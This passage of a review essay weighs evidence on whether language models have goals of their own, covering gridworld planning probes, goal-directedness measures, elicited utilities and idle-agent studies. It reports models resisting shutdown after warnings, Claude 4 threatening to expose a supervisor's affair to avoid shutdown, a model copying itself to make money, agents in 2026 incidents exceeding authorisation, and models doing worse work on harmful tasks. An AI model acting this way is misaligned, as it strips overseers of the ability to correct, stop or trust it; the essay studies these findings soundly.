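Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2025 with its weights open to inspection. The model received a complete text map of a square grid with a goal square marked on it, and had to reach the goal one move at a time. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open fields to mazes. A run ended in failure if it took more than one and a half times as many moves as the shortest path.

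The model chose the best available move about 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In some grids, the key opened a door that blocked the way to the goal. In others, there was no door, so the key was useless. A third kind of grid had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them.

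| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that collected the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Useless key on one of two equal paths | 71.4% | 67.3% |

The model handled the necessary key almost perfectly, collecting it as a step towards the goal. But it also collected a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves in those grids were towards the key. When two paths were equal, it favoured the one with the key. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with 100 pairs of runs, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

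Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this competed with the instruction to reach the goal. If so, the model's attraction to keys probably came from imitation. Langosco and colleagues had seen reward produce a similar attraction. They trained an agent to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

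Arghal and colleagues tested what GPT-OSS-20B represented about the grid by training a small network to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity. About 70% of the predictions were correct. The decoded maps were blurred, but even on the largest grids they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. They showed walls less accurately.

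These maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, as if the model had been heading efficiently for a slightly misplaced goal. But a misplaced goal would make some wrong moves look right by chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. The figure was 88% in nearly open grids and only 37% in mazes, where such chance matches are less likely.

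Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. Their decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right only 7% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it, and the maps' accuracy also fell from about 75% to 60%. The model seems to have represented the whole route roughly at first, and then mainly the next step.

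Unlike the Sokoban study, this one didn't show that the decoded plans controlled the moves. When the researchers replaced the activity they had decoded the plans from, one layer at a time, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it answered.

A decoded map is closer to a belief than to a desire, because knowing which square is the goal is different from being disposed to go there. A decoded plan is a better sign of a desire, but it might only forecast what the model is about to do. The edits in Sokoban were strong evidence that the plan was more than a forecast.

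Even a plan that controls the model's moves needn't come from a standing desire, one that lasts from task to task. Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B to reach the goal square, and there is no reason to think it would have gone there without the instruction. Its disposition to go there could have ended when it arrived, which is compatible with weak inertness. The useless key is more suggestive of a standing desire, because nobody had asked the model to collect it. But a model that wanted keys would take some trouble to get one, and would do so in other games and under other instructions. The model collected the key in about a sixth of the runs, which could equally reflect a habit of drifting towards things that are usually worth having.

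## What models' behaviour shows about their goals

Telling a desire from a habit is even harder in the strongest models, because their developers rarely let outsiders examine the weights. Most evidence about what these models want therefore comes from their behaviour.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's interpretationism into a number by comparing two ways of predicting a system's choices. One is to assume that it picks at random. The other is to assume that it pursues a stated goal fairly reliably, so that the probability of its choosing an action $a$ is

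$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a']}}.$$

Here $U$ is how well the outcome meets the goal, and $\beta$ is how reliably the system pursues the goal. If $\beta$ is 0, the system acts at random. The score is how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than chance does, using whichever $\beta$ fits best.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. Someone who assumes that it moves at random gives each direction a probability of one half. Someone who assumes that it wants the cheese does best by giving the cheese's direction a probability of 0.9. Scoring each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual move, the average advantage of assuming the goal is

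$$0.9\log 0.9 + 0.1\log 0.1 - \log 0.5 \approx 0.37$$

nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A mouse that chose by tossing a coin would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Scores add up over repeated choices. After 20 choices by the 90% mouse, its record would typically be about 1,600 times more probable if it wanted the cheese than if it moved at random.

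We learn less about a system's goals when it reaches an easy target than when it reaches a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world by enlarging the target area from one square to four. Agents that played perfectly scored lower on goal-directedness with the larger target, because more of the possible routes would have reached it by accident.

A system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. If nobody reads a predictor's forecasts, the predictor can't count as aiming at a bank run. To test whether it was weakly inert, researchers would have to let people act on the forecasts and then see whether the goal of causing a run helped to predict what it announced. They might not have to wait for a run, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system influences a later event only through certain earlier ones, it scores at least as high for the earlier events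 as for the later one.

The measure's main weakness is that researchers have to choose which outcomes to look at. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little, since any fixed behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way. If researchers overlook the outcome a system really pursues, its score may be misleadingly low, so a low score is weak evidence that a system is inert. A high score can mislead too, since a clockwork mouse that always turned towards the smell of cheese would also score 0.69, whether or not it compared the two directions.

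### Separating effort from ability

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

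In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong. Suppose stacking at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it measured as well as it could. If its towers average 17 cm, its score is two thirds, because it gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random stacking.

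The researchers tested each model on the parts of the task separately to find out what it could do. They asked it to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that accurately. They did the same for other skills, such as finding ways to arrange the blocks into two equal towers.

Most of the eight models fell short of what they could do, especially when they had to gather information. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort.

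Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", or that its answer didn't matter. It built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its estimated ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and that order mostly held when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the model would rebuild it. This suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model and not just a reaction to one prompt.

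A model may score low because it has a competing aim, so a low score doesn't show that it is closer to wanting nothing. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which would compete with careful measuring.

The prompt supplied the goal in all of these tasks. The models chose actions for their effect on the tower, which counts against strong inertness, at least once a model has an instruction. Nobody tested whether the models cared what happened to the tower afterwards, so the results don't bear on weak inertness. The models were also much weaker than the agents of late 2026.

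### What behaviour can't settle

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measurement of goal-directedness reveals an objective property of a system, partly because we can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a model that keeps solving maths problems after a shutdown warning may be trying to finish the problems, follow its original instruction or stay switched on, and each of these goals predicts what it did. Researchers can rule out some of them by changing the circumstances, but there will always be finer distinctions they haven't tested.

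Other agents make it harder to infer goals from behaviour. Suppose two mice are competing for cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. To work out the best move, each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation soon becomes too large to do. Most measures avoid this by assuming a single agent, but real AI agents deal with people and with one another.

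Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained another network to identify from the weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. But it was given only raw weights, which make it hard to identify what a network has learned. The researchers who studied the Sokoban player looked at its internal activity instead, and could change its moves by editing the plans they found there.

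If Dennett is right, having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way, so the objection is less damaging than it sounds. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools. They mainly warn against treating a score as a measurement of something inside the machine, like its temperature.

Knowing a system's goal may still not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments so as to get the best results for patients. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure. Two different models of how the disease works fit all the earlier results perfectly, but they disagree about the new patients:

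| Patients | Good results with treatment A | Good results with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the other model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B if it has learned one of these models and A if it has learned the other. We can't tell which it has learned by watching it treat the earlier patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out an action in a new situation, and that this is easier if similar situations were common in the data. But, as with AlphaZero and the plug, a model that shows no interest in anything outside its task during testing may still act differently when it has options it didn't have in the tests.

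### Preferences that nobody assigned

A tower-building task can't show whether a model has goals of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that no prompt had supplied. They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

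They then tried to explain each model's answers by giving every outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right).$$

The symbol $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick outcome 1 about 84% of the time.

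This worked better with more capable models. One test was whether preferences went round in circles, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Random answers would form such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' answers did so less than 1% of the time. These models also tended to value a gamble at the average value of its possible results, and a situation according to where it was likely to lead. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

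Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, though they were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion. The researchers did not find that the models actively resisted attempts to change them.

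The prompts supplied the options but not the ranking. If the ranking is a desire, the models aren't weakly inert, because they prefer some states of the world far beyond their answers. But it could also be a belief about which outcomes are better. A historian might rank Roman emperors consistently without wanting any of them to rule again. Larger models' rankings also resembled one another more closely, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because the models learned from largely the same text. This resemblance would be unsurprising if the models had mainly learned what people tend to value.

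The forced choice is another problem, since *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that answers to two-option questions depend heavily on the wording and generalise poorly to other settings. The trade of ten lives for one is also hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving $N$ people from a country is $a \ln N + b$. If two countries have the same $a$ and their values of $b$ differ by $\Delta b$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b / a}$. With $a = 0.1$, a gap of only 0.23 produces a rate of about ten to one. A large exchange rate may therefore reflect a strong preference between nationalities, or a slight preference combined with little sensitivity to the number of lives.

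### Whether the preferences affect what models do

If a model wants an outcome, it should be willing to work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first repeated the forced choices and found preferences coherent enough to predict 94% of the answers they had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without being told what was at stake.

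The researchers compared the effect of the prize with the effects of other changes to the prompt. If a change made no difference, the judges would prefer each version about half the time.

| Version tested | Compared with | How often the judges preferred the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model had ranked highly | Prize it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
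| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning would fund something harmful | No stated prize | 40.5% |

The models could write better or worse, and the judges could tell the difference, but offering the models a prize they preferred didn't improve their essays. They wrote no better when offered the chance to save 1,000 lives than when offered nothing. Letting them reason before writing didn't change this. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the forced choices don't identify desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences would motivate an animal.

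This is the best evidence against reading the rankings as desires, so it supports weak inertness. But a good professional translator may work equally hard whichever charity benefits and still care which one it is. The models might also have doubted that any sponsor existed. In Zhou and Ackerman's own test with harmful prizes, the models did worse work when success would have paid for something bad, although nobody had told them to. This would count against weak inertness if they wanted to prevent the harm, but not if they were partly refusing out of habit, which is possible because developers train models to refuse harmful requests.

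Other studies have found that models' preferences have some influence on their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted at a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. If their persistence followed their own preferences among the recipients, it would be better evidence of a desire than a list of choices. At present, models' preferences seem to affect what they recommend and refuse more reliably than how hard they work.

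### Resisting shutdown

The best-known evidence that models might want to stay on is an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which three of thirteen models usually kept solving maths problems after a shutdown warning. These three resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, but the rates depended heavily on the instructions. According to Thorstad, telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers explained that it should allow the shutdown even if this stopped it from finishing its task. The rate fell to 2% only when they told it that this instruction took priority over every other.

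One clear sentence would be unlikely to remove a strong desire to survive. A model that was trying to finish its task and treated the shutdown warning as an obstacle would behave much as these models did. GPT-5 and o3 seem to fit this explanation well. Grok 4 fits it less well because it kept resisting after the researchers had said that shutdown mattered more than the task, though it may just have been bad at weighing conflicting instructions.

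In the Google DeepMind follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the resistance disappeared when they explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made a model that feared for its existence resist more. Thorstad adds that the original study covered only one task, in which carrying on did no significant harm, and that most of the thirteen models gave little cause for concern.

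The goal of solving the problems therefore probably came from the prompt. The experiment counts against strong inertness, because the models treated an event outside the mathematics as something that could stop them from finishing. It is little evidence against weak inertness, because the task was still unfinished. It also illustrates how a weakly inert machine could resist being interrupted before it has answered.

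In a more dramatic case from Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This resembles many stories about machines more closely than it resembles an engineer's interest in finishing sums, so the model may have been acting as a character in such a story would.

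### Instrumental goals and idle agents

Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. If reward training gives models goals, models that have had more of it should be more likely to seek things like money, copies of themselves or freedom from supervision. Yufei He and colleagues proposed this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), which compares models trained directly on reward, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings. They reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

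A comparison like this can't isolate the effect of reward. The models differed in size, training text and planning ability, so one group might think of more ways to make money without wanting it more. People's ratings are also a kind of reward. A better experiment would train copies of one base model with different amounts of reward and check that they remained equally capable.

The money-making goal came from the prompt, and the attempt at copying was a means to it. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, thinks we should expect this. An AI system's purposes, like those of a bed, come from the people who make and use it. But a system given a long-term purpose will need things like resources and continued operation to achieve it. Other instrumental behaviour may arise when training, instructions and surroundings combine in ways that nobody planned. On this view,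 a company can't remove every instrumental goal by giving its agents harmless tasks, because some come with any long task. This counts against strong inertness in an agent that is working on a task, but it doesn't show that the agent wants anything once the task is done.

The most direct way to look for goals that no prompt supplied is to give an agent no task. Stefan Szeider did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), with 18 runs across six leading models. A program kept prompting each model to think and act, and let it store memories. The agents fell into three patterns. Some carried out projects over many rounds, some investigated how their own thinking worked, and others developed theories about their own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run.

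These habits weren't in the prompt, so the agents had standing tendencies, which would be surprising if the agents were strongly inert. But the program required them to keep producing something. Someone who must talk for an hour on any subject will choose one, and may choose the same one each time, without wanting to talk. Like the patients who had lost their drive, the models might have done nothing if the prompting had stopped. It would be better evidence of a desire if an agent overcame obstacles to continue its project, or returned to it after being given other work. Most of the projects also had little to do with the world outside the program, so the study provides very little evidence about weak inertness.

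### When failures look random

If a model were secretly pursuing a wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, while variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose you ask an agent to spend exactly \$100 on office supplies. If it spends \$110 every time, all its error is bias, and it might be following a rule of its own. If it spends \$90 half the time and \$110 the other half, the average is right and all its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance.

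The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of size was mixed, but in several experiments larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues expect that when future systems fail at long, difficult tasks, the failures will often look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

This partly conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. But the two groups measured different things. A model has far more opportunity to go wrong in a task with hundreds of steps than in a short answer to "A or B?", so it could have coherent preferences and still act incoherently over a long task.

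The finding is good evidence against a single hidden goal that controls everything a model does, but weaker evidence against goals that appear only occasionally. Suppose an agent does exactly what it should in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth skilfully pursues something else, with the same result each time it does so. By this measure, 90% of its error would be variance, even though its behaviour in the tenth run would be far from random. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that each conversation might create a separate agent, we should expect this kind of inconsistency.

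Incoherence does not make a system inert either. The researchers supplied the goals in most such tasks, and a model can try to achieve a goal and fail in a different way each time. So we can infer little about strong inertness from the result. It supports weak inertness only indirectly, by making it less likely that one persistent preference about the world explains the models' mistakes.

### Boudry's case that AI wants nothing much

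In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" misleads people who worry about AI taking over. He says an animal's goals are a bundle of drives that it has in every situation, held together by an impulse to preserve itself, whereas a computer's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no sense of self. A language model will stay idle indefinitely if nobody prompts it.

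Boudry attributes the difference to evolution. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes benefit because moths that deceive predators leave more offspring. A language model gains nothing similar by misleading someone, because its success doesn't affect how many copies of it are made. He therefore thinks that models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love. He accepts that this appearance can be worrying, and that systems which copied themselves and competed in the wild might eventually evolve real drives.

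Some of the evidence fits Boudry's view well. The models that stopped resisting when they learned they would be wiped and replaced didn't behave like animals fighting for their lives. Zhou and Ackerman's models didn't work harder for the outcomes they had ranked highest. He is also right that intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine an instinct for self-preservation, which is close to the separability claim.

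But his account of where drives come from, like Butlin's account of goals, doesn't tell us what a system is disposed to do now. A factory-made exact copy of a moth would avoid birds just as well as the original. In the thin sense of desire, a model that works around obstacles to finish a task wants to finish it, even if it has nothing to gain. Boudry's claim that models want only what people have programmed into them is also misleading, because nobody programmed the CoinRun agent to run past the coin. Developers choose the rewards and the training text, and then have to find out what the model has learned from them.

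Models do wait for input, but this matters less for agents, which run in a program that keeps calling the model until the work is done. In several serious incidents in 2026, AI agents given ordinary assignments went far beyond what anyone had authorised in order to complete them. Those agents needed only an assigned goal and enough freedom to pursue it, not evolved drives.

Boudry's narrow targets are goals in the thin sense, so a working agent isn't strongly inert even if he is right about everything else. His argument better supports weak inertness, since a target that depends on the context might disappear when the context does. Researchers could test this more directly than they have so far by letting an agent finish its task, leaving it running with the same tools, and seeing whether it does anything to protect the result.
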